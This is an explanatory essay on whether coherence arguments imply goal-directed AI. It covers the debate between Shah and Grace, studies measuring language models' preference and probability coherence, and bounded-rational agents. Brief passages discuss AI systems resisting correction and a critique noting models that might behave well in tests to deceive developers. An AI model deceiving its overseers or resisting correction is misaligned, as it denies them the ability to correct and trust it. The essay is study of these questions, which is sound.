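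Another way to limit individuation is to require outcomes to be world states, which are snapshots of the world at a particular time. Shah replies that the theorem permits this restriction but doesn't require it, and that snapshots leave out some things we care about, such as whether someone kept a promise. He also doubts that the restriction would be enough unless the snapshots were very coarse. A detailed snapshot would include the position of the robot's arm, or the records in the academic's office of her exchanges with the dean.

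The axioms regain some content if we fix the list of outcomes and learn what the agent would do in situations that never arise, such as choices among gambles over whole histories. Shah accepted this when a commenter raised it, but thought his main conclusion still held, because one can't derive danger from coherence without a further assumption about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

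### The premise about outcomes

Some of Shah's critics accept his argument but think it was unnecessary. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, wrote in a review of the post that Yudkowsky had claimed that if an agent is goal-directed, we should model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that he had never meant to derive goals from the theorems. Omohundro's argument also has this form, since he defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Shah later said that he expects people to build goal-directed systems. His post was meant to show that this expectation rests on intuitions about AI and doesn't follow from a theorem.

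Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. One can always defend an agent with circular preferences among fruits by saying that it likes trading them in that order. But AI developers often use reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. When the score depends on later results, circular strategies score worse than others, so training selects against them. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection also selected against such strategies in animals, which is why animals mostly act as if they ranked their desires.

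A commenter answered that this argument makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that the outcomes of its actions are what matter to the agent. The second is that such an agent, if capable enough, will behave like an expected utility maximiser and seek resources. Coherence arguments can support only the second. Yudkowsky's point about training is a reason to believe that outcomes will matter to AI systems, and the commenter thought it a good one, since developers already train models by grading them on tasks whose results a program can check. Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that the term "coherence arguments" had always also covered reasoning about training. Whatever we call it, the combined argument includes a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, which no theorem can establish.

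The prediction also has limits. Training penalises circular behaviour only where it lowers the score, so a system could keep inconsistent preferences about matters the graders ignore. A system could also score highly in training without pursuing results everywhere else.

The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care about finishing with lots of pretend money, but they love to see a share price hit 69 or 666. Anyone who wanted the money could easily profit from them, and the students wouldn't mind. Another participant replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. This is a good reason to expect coherent prices, but the students drop out only because traders need money to influence prices. Whether AI systems that ignore outcomes would similarly lose their influence depends on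 how developers and customers choose among them.

Customers will probably prefer systems that can finish long, complicated tasks. Some people argue that these tasks require coherence, because a system has to direct many actions at one result without repeatedly undoing its own work. A sceptic replied that a system might pursue one result throughout a task and still have no aims that last beyond it. He also observed that people become more capable by studying, earning money and making powerful friends, but more coherent by reflecting on what they want. An agent with limited computation has to divide it between becoming more capable and becoming more coherent.

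Physical limits rule out many of the strangest agents. A system that makes one yes-or-no observation per second can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different series of observations in five minutes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate, arbitrary action for each. The co-author who suggested the repair to Shah's construction therefore argued that real agents must treat many histories alike, which brings them closer to caring about states. But Shah pointed out that a machine can twitch at random without storing anything. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, likewise accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

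An agent can also care about both outcomes and how it achieves them. A research assistant might want to finish an experiment and also want to stay within its instructions, and these preferences can be coherent together. If developers can give a system such preferences and the preferences last, then the system's coherence is weaker evidence that it will resist correction. Kosoy similarly distinguishes strong goal-directedness, with fixed preferences and consistent beliefs, from a weaker form in which a system plans far ahead but keeps learning what its user wants. She expects safe systems to have the weaker form, but thinks it makes sense to study the strong form because it is simpler.

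Bales also concludes that the simple argument from exploitation to expected utility maximisation fails, although he thinks we can learn something from the way it fails about how to model advanced AI.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness. AI Impacts, which published her essay, takes the same position in its summary *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). But Grace thinks logical implication is the wrong test for a forecast, because coherence is already a reason for concern if it makes goal-directed behaviour more likely.

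She also argues that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has. It isn't enough that an observer can invent a utility function that fits the behaviour. Suppose a creature twitches on the ground, but its own preferences don't favour twitching. If it notices this and can change, it will stop, even though an observer could have described every twitch as optimal.

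In a more realistic case, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and the user can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may have a preference that explains these choices, such as enjoying agreeing with salespeople, and then it has made no mistake. But if it cares only about the user's money and access to the gym, and weighs them differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

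Grace's argument requires preferences to be more than patterns in behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and we would expect their car to drive off once they agree. Similarly, the mechanisms inside a single agent can conflict in ways that its present behaviour doesn't reveal.

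She sees three ways incoherence could lead to change. The agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may make it more coherent because this improves its results, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to know decision theory, since the money wasted through incoherence is already an incentive.

Grace argues that reform would make an agent more goal-directed, even though coherence is compatible with twitching, because the reformed agent will probably resemble its former self with fewer conflicts. If it used to value a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less effort working against itself, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree. AI systems that have anything like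 preferences will probably start with ordinary ones, about money, points or clicks, so few of them should end up wanting an exact series of twitches.

She offers these as plausible hypotheses and hasn't tested them. The example of the balls also depends on what sort of incoherence the agent has. An agent that will buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it back for ten loses five blue balls each time. But if it has a preferential gap, like the woman with the egg and the album, it can avoid that loss by remembering what it has given up, so it has much less reason to settle on a single price.

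Some pressure to change an agent comes from disagreement with its owner. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days may be coherent. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the agent even though the agent has no reason to change itself.

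One participant in the discussion of these arguments warned against using utilities to design AI systems. He compared it to designing an artificial liver from a score for patients' overall health. A doctor might use such a score to decide whom to treat first, but it contains no information about how livers work.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace isn't sure whether a truly incoherent creature should want to become coherent by its own standards. In the earlier example, the academic's loss of $60 is bad according to her preference for having more money, but she thought each of her three exchanges was worth more than its fee. It isn't obvious why she should revise one of those three preferences when she could instead stop minding the loss of $60.

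An inconsistency in some of an agent's preferences can spread to others. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If it follows these judgements through, it must be indifferent between $1 and $2. By repeating such exchanges, it can move between any two sums of money, and so between any two things it would trade for money. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that valued everything equally would have no objection to becoming either more coherent or less coherent.

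This conclusion depends on the agent following every comparison through, which people with inconsistent preferences don't do. Grace notes that they don't regard everything as equally good, and has the impression that they become more coherent over time. This may be because most of a person's preferences agree with one another, so the person can use them to judge the few that don't. An AI system might do the same, but it would have to notice the conflicts and tend to resolve them in favour of the majority.

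The pressures from designers and competitors don't depend on this. A developer can correct the assistant's dealings with the gym whether or not the assistant minds losing money. Grace says she doesn't know how strong these pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't stopped people from making inconsistent choices in the Allais problem. But she adds that computers have sometimes quickly matched abilities that took people that long to develop, so the human record may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems will change.

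## How coherent AI systems have been found to be

Grace could only guess how strongly AI systems would be pushed towards coherence, but researchers have since begun to measure how coherent they are. Nearly all of this work concerns large language models, programs that developers train to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some studies test whether a model's stated preferences and probabilities are consistent with each other, and others test whether it acts consistently over a long task. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, because choosing between two sentences takes a single step and repairing software takes many.

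### Choosing between outcomes

In the best-known study of stated preferences, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

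From the answers they estimated a utility function for each model. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and the model's utility for it on a given occasion varies randomly around that average with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers didn't use to fit it, the better a single ranking with some noise describes the model.

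The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of randomly chosen triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

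These results are good evidence against the view that language models' preferences are merely random, but weaker evidence that those preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to record a lack of preference. For example, when they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" regardless of which was listed first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they cut it to $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders did make the utility function fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. Changes of thousands of dollars are too large to distinguish indifference from a gap, but adding $50 to the $3,000 would help, as in the case of Simon's job seeker.

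### Wording and order

Language models often answer differently when someone rewords a question or reorders the options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises this problem for surveys that compare a model's values with those of human cultures. Such surveys assume that the results reflect the model rather than the test's design, that a model's answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

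Mazeika and colleagues ran checks of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the questions. The utilities remained highly correlated. But these utilities were estimated from many answers, so they can be stable even if single answers aren't.

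Averaging can make a model look more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and sanctity. The researchers sorted them into six groups by severity and presented each group in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

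In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random answers to all 21 pairs would fit a ranking in only about one set in 416. Only eight sets still fitted a ranking when every answer had to have a probability of at least 0.9, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two violations changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons and nearly reversed one of Grok's rankings. A model that always chose the first violation would show this pattern. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same order, that model's choices would be perfectly transitive. Transitivity within one set is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing the principles.

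Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets and found a single ranking for four of the five models. These four rankings were nearly identical, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning and read each choice from the probabilities of the first word or symbol of the answer, so models that reason first might do better.

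Models are more consistent when the options are simpler. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments that were worse in both respects. However, moving an investment to another position on the list, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The choice itself changed only when the model was nearly indifferent. Their test of completeness checks whether a model answers with one of the offered labels, so it doesn't detect preferential gaps either.

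### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat departures from a model's ranking as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models with publicly available parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a runaway car should hit.

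If a model with one ranking and the same amount of noise on every item usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

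Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several consistent rankings. If it follows one of three rankings with equal probability (A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B), it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for human answers.

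This doesn't refute everything in *Utility Engineering*, whose utility model allows more noise on some outcomes than on others. That utility model can fit some violations of the condition, but not a cycle of majority choices like the one about the athlete. Several rankings also don't necessarily mean several sets of values. It took almost five rankings to describe the answers that one small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave about city populations, where only one ranking is correct.

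### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, whereas a model that merely says it prefers a parrot to a kayak receives neither. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions. In another, they chose between pieces of professional work, with 720 pairs drawn from 180 tasks. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, and their scores on an index that combines several tests of capability ranged from 12 to 57.

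More capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding and extends it to newer models and to choices with at least some consequence. The models also showed preferences that developers had no obvious reason to train, such as choosing the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

Both studies find a correlation between capability and coherence across models. More capable models usually also differ in size, training data and training methods, so the correlation doesn't show that capability itself produces coherence. The correlation is consistent with the argument that training pressure produces coherence, but neither study tested this by varying that pressure.

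Consistent preferences may also have little influence on how well a model performs tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites research in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A utility function fitted to a model's choices therefore summarizes those choices, and researchers have to test separately whether it predicts anything else.

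### Betting against a model

The Dutch book is a similar test for probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 answers from 15 models asked to forecast the returns of individual shares. In the basic version, the models gave the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. The ranges overlapped or combined in known ways, so the researchers could calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by treating a model's probabilities as prices.

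In one case a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the adjoining range and 0.8167 for the two combined. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the other two. A bettor can exploit this as the bookmaker exploited the fruit grower, by buying a third of a ticket on each separate range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined one. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and the bettor keeps a third of the difference between 0.8167 and 0.7833, about 0.011.

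The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, however, since a forecaster could be perfectly coherent while being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, which is almost certainly false.

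Coherence also depended on the questions. Profits rose when the researchers added questions linking two shares or several days, because the model had more relationships to get wrong. Adding a relevant news headline made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the profit tenfold. A low profit on one set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee coherence on a larger set.

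The size of the profit is meaningful only because Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake. Without a cap, a bettor could multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a simpler test that records only whether a sure loss is possible. The test checks whether a model gives the same probability to two descriptions of the same event, whether it ever rates a broader event as less likely than a narrower event within it, and whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

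*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) extends the calculation to probabilities that change over time. It compares the probabilities a model gives now with the average of those it expects to give after learning more. If the largest difference for any event is D, a bettor who can't take more than the model has can guarantee a win of up to D/(1 + D) of the model's starting wealth. If D is 0.25, the limit is a fifth of that wealth.

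These figures measure how exploitable the model was under the rules of the bet. Andrews and Sarkar asked most of their questions in separate sessions, so the model, unlike the grower, couldn't compare its prices.

### Consistency over a long task

The hypothesis that more capable systems are less coherent comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google. He argued that acting only to maximise one utility function is a severe constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, five others ranked these by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. The six gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that the five had ranked as more intelligent.

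The survey measured people's impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in a government than in a worm because a government does more things. A commenter on Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that AI systems come about very differently from humans and animals, so the trend may not apply to them.

To measure behaviour directly, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same problems at least 30 times each. They split the error on a problem into two parts:

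error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, so it measures the mistakes a model makes every time. Variance is the scatter of individual results around their average. The researchers call the share of a model's total error that comes from variance its error-incoherence.

Suppose three systems each make 30 attempts at a programming task with one automatic test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the correct result is 1.

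| System | Passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

System A fails in the same way every time, so its error is entirely systematic. System C almost always succeeds and is the best of the three, but it is also the most incoherent by this measure because its few failures are mostly random.

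Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, and on 500 programming tasks. The share of the models' error that was random rose on problems where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Such problems tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a substantially larger share of their error was random.

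The effect of model size was less clear. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the random share of errors fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models of up to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

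Allowing more reasoning slightly lowered the random share for most models. Averaging several answers to the same question lowered it more, since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The table gives some reason for caution about the results on size. With a single test, the random share always equals the pass rate, so a system that improves will look more incoherent. As the Qwen3 models grew, accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, which may explain part of the rise in the random share there. But accuracy also improved on easy questions, where the random share fell. The same arithmetic can't explain the result on length, because the models failed more often on longer problems, which should have reduced the random share if nothing else had changed.

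The finding about length is therefore the stronger of the two, at least for these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier. It gives reason to doubt that a system with orderly preferences between short descriptions will also pursue one result steadily through a long task. It is compatible with the studies of preferences, because a system can rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about.

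### Capable but incoherent

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, replies that the random share of a system's errors is weak evidence for this conclusion. By that measure, a system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critique also objects that the study practically excludes systems that deceive their developers, since a system that behaved well in tests in order to pursue another aim later would make few errors to analyse.

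The researchers acknowledge a related limit, which is that their tasks have clear correct answers and they believe training rewarded roughly what the developers wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

Another objection is that capable systems may be incoherent, but this does not make them safe. A forum reply to the essay, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, interprets the essay's argument as relying on the premise that one agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently. That premise is false, because people have driven many species to extinction even though they rank in the survey as less coherent than simpler animals. Jakub therefore suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

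Random failures can also add up. If a system deletes a company's records in one run out of every hundred and otherwise works perfectly, 99% of its error is random. A company that runs it a thousand times should still expect to lose its records about ten times.

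## Rational action when computation is costly

An agent that checked all its preferences and probabilities for consistency before acting would usually act too late. The coherent model avoids this problem by assuming that computation takes no time. When computation does take time, it is less clear what a rational agent should do. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, compares four answers.

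### Four notions of rationality

A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. No real machine can do this. In a chess tournament, for example, it would have to play the best available move every turn without using any time on its clock.

A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the choice that was best when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every continuation to the end of the game has this property, but it will lose on time before it chooses a move. Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

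A metalevel rational agent carries out the best series of computations for each decision and then acts on the result. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking account of the cost of deliberation. A chess player with three minutes for a move should examine the lines that will lead her to the best move in that time. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

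A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on its machine in its environment. This standard applies to whole programs rather than single actions or trains of thought. Russell and Subramanian prefer it because designers control programs, and every action or computation of a machine comes from its program.

We can write the definition as a maximisation. Let M be the machine, E the environment and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. A bounded-optimal program is then

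l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that M can run.

V already accounts for the value lost through delay. While a program is computing, it does nothing else and the world keeps changing, which affects the value of the resulting history.

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory holds about 67 million bits, so it can store any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result under tournament conditions. Some program therefore always meets the standard, although nobody knows which.

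The utility function in this definition is the designer's. The program need not contain an explicit copy of it, or anything resembling a belief or a preference. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, so a simple set of reflexes could be bounded-optimal if it outperformed every planner that could run on the same machine.

### Three rules and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove that they can construct bounded-optimal programs for some simple tasks. In one example, an agent has to respond before a deadline and has three rules for choosing its response. The quick rule takes 2 seconds and yields a response worth 0.2 on average, the medium rule takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slow rule takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. The agent can run several rules in turn. At the deadline, it uses the response from the best rule it has finished, or gets nothing if it hasn't finished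 any.

If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the best single rule that will finish in time. With 6 seconds available, that is the medium rule. If there is no deadline but each second lowers the result's value by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single rule for which quality minus c times running time is highest.

Running several rules can help when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The medium rule alone then has a 50% chance of finishing, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent runs the quick rule first, it has a response worth 0.2 ready from 2 to 7 seconds and one worth 0.5 after that, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the medium rule alone. If the quick rule took only 1 second, running it first would be better.

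| Program | Value if the quick rule takes 2 seconds | Value if it takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

With many rules, there are too many sequences to list in this way. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one best sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality and running time, and give an algorithm that uses this fact to build one.

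They tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which must read the postcode on each letter and send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. The sorter could use any of 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. The best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This was at about six letters a minute, the rate at which both programs performed best. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable, because the sequence already has a quick answer if the next letter comes early.

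These proofs cover only programs that run a fixed sequence of rules, and the designer must know how good and how fast each rule is. Russell and Subramanian show that if the designer has to learn the rules and their qualities from examples, small learning errors cause only a small loss. They don't find the best program that could run on a general-purpose computer, which they expect to be very difficult.

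### Allowing for a faster machine

Bounded optimality is a fragile property, because a slightly faster processor can change which program is best. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and they deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. Suppose we can measure the complexity n of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

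V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where kM is a version of M that runs k times faster. In other words, in complex enough environments, the program would match any rival if only its own machine were k times faster. This means little if k is enormous, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge.

With this allowance, a single program can handle any pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, until it receives a signal to respond. A machine four times faster is enough to make up for the wasted work. If the deadline is T seconds, the first stage that lasts at least T seconds on the original machine lasts less than 2T. All the stages up to and including that one take less than 4T seconds in total, so the faster machine finishes them before T.

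In the three-rule example, the stages are to do nothing, run the quick rule, run it again and run the slow rule. On the faster machine, the agent has a response worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine never produces a response worth more than 0.5, and takes 7 seconds to reach that value if it starts with the quick rule.

### What a computation is worth

Good's idea of weighing the benefit of deliberation against its cost is still useful, even if no agent can apply it perfectly. Russell and Eric Wefald made it precise by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of the computation.

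The fruit grower gets 60 if she picks early, 100 if she waits and the week is dry, and 0 if she waits and it hails. She thinks the probability of hail is 0.3, so waiting is worth 70. She expects that an hour of arithmetic on her old weather readings would change that probability to either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances. At 0.1 she would wait, which would be worth 90. At 0.5 waiting would be worth only 50, so she would pick early and get 60. On average she would get 75, which is 5 more than she expects from waiting now. If an hour of her time costs 2, the arithmetic is worth a net 3 and she should do it. If the hour costs 6, she should skip the arithmetic and wait.

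Now suppose the arithmetic could only bring her probability to 0.2 or 0.4. Waiting would then be worth 80 or 60, which is never worse than picking early. The arithmetic would improve her forecast without improving her decision, so she shouldn't spend even a minute on it.

This calculation considers one computation at a time, which can be a mistake. Suppose that if the first notebook brings her to 0.4, a second will bring her to either 0.2 or 0.6, again with equal chances. The first notebook still can't improve her decision by itself. But if she reaches 0.4, the second raises her expected payoff from 60 to 70, because she will pick early at 0.6. She has an even chance of reaching 0.4, so planning to open the second notebook if she does gains her 5 on average. If each notebook costs 1, this plan costs 1.5 on average and is well worth it, but someone who looked only one step ahead would never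 open the first notebook.

For this reason, the full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that the agent will continue to compute optimally after the present step. The agent then faces a sequential decision problem in which the states are its own beliefs, the moves are computations, and each computation has a cost. It should stop computing when no computation has a positive value.

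Solving this problem exactly is intractable. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent that already reasons well would probably do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it would reach the same solution after more computation. A moderate amount of metareasoning can be better than none or perfect metareasoning. Researchers have improved planning programs with the one-step calculation, despite its blind spot.

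The method matters for programs that choose a move in a game by simulating many random continuations. *Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that deciding which move to simulate next is what statisticians call a selection problem. Programmers often use rules designed for a different problem, that of a gambler at a row of slot machines who wins or loses money on every pull. A simulated defeat uses only computing time, so it can be worth simulating a bad-looking move if the result might change the program's final choice. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, which can also vary how long they reason before answering.

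### Deciding how long to think

The grower spent some time working out whether to open her notebook. Should she first have worked out whether that time was worth spending? The philosopher David Thorstad describes this regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, she could choose how to think about it, and before that, how to choose a way of thinking. Each added choice seems to make the description of her problem more complete, for the same reason as the one before, so there is no obvious place to stop.

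Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the regress formally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A perfectly rational agent looks for the policy π that maximizes utility U(π). An agent that accounts for the cost of thinking looks for the policy that maximizes U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. But if we call this difference U′(π), the agent is again trying to maximize a function, and it has left out the cost of evaluating U′. The new problem is also usually harder than the original one.

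Some theorists try to handle all the levels at once. Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that the series of ever richer decision problems converges to a limit that contains every option the agent has, including every way of deliberating. A rational agent could then be one that takes the best option in the limit. Others look for a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that these models seem far from the situation of a limited agent, which rarely works with a description full of facts about its own deliberation. He also reports Mongin's finding that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation produces the same action whatever the state of the world, which means the agent ignores all evidence.

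Under bounded optimality, the designer does the optimising by comparing programs in advance, and the agent runs the one it has. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* similarly argues that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. The designer's work can also save more time than it takes if the agent makes enough decisions. If she spends 1,000 hours finding a procedure that saves one second per decision, she recovers the time after 3.6 million decisions, which a mail sorter running continuously at six letters a minute could make in a little over a year.

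The designer must still decide how long to go on designing, so she faces the same regress. This doesn't undermine the standard, because a program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody has worked out that it is, just as a route can be the shortest between two towns before anyone has measured it. Because of the regress, an agent can't justify every step of its thinking by further thinking, but some ways of thinking can still be better than others.

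We can also treat the choice of a program as an ordinary decision. In the framework of *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), the agent chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program. This partly answers Savage, who suspected that including the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, because an outsider can consistently compare programs after subtracting their costs. An agent making the comparison for itself would still incur further computation costs.

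The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* that a realistic agent can't aim to find the best plan, and that plans can't be compared simply by their expected values. He proposes a theory called locally global planning as an alternative to maximisation.

Ortega and colleagues have a different answer. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise U without considering the cost of thinking, but runs out of resources at a moment it couldn't foresee and has to act on the best policy it has found by then. To an outside observer, the agent appears to have deliberately balanced utility against the cost of thinking. The balance is part of the observer's description, so the agent doesn't need to calculate it.

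### Paying for information

Ortega and colleagues build a mathematical model on this idea. Before it deliberates, the agent would choose each option x with some probability Q(x), which reflects its habits or prior knowledge. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). The agent's net value is its expected utility minus the cost of the change:

F(P) = Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

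The second sum measures how far the final probabilities have moved from the original ones, and is zero if they haven't changed. The number α, the agent's precision, sets the penalty for each unit of information, so a high α means that deliberation is penalized only lightly.

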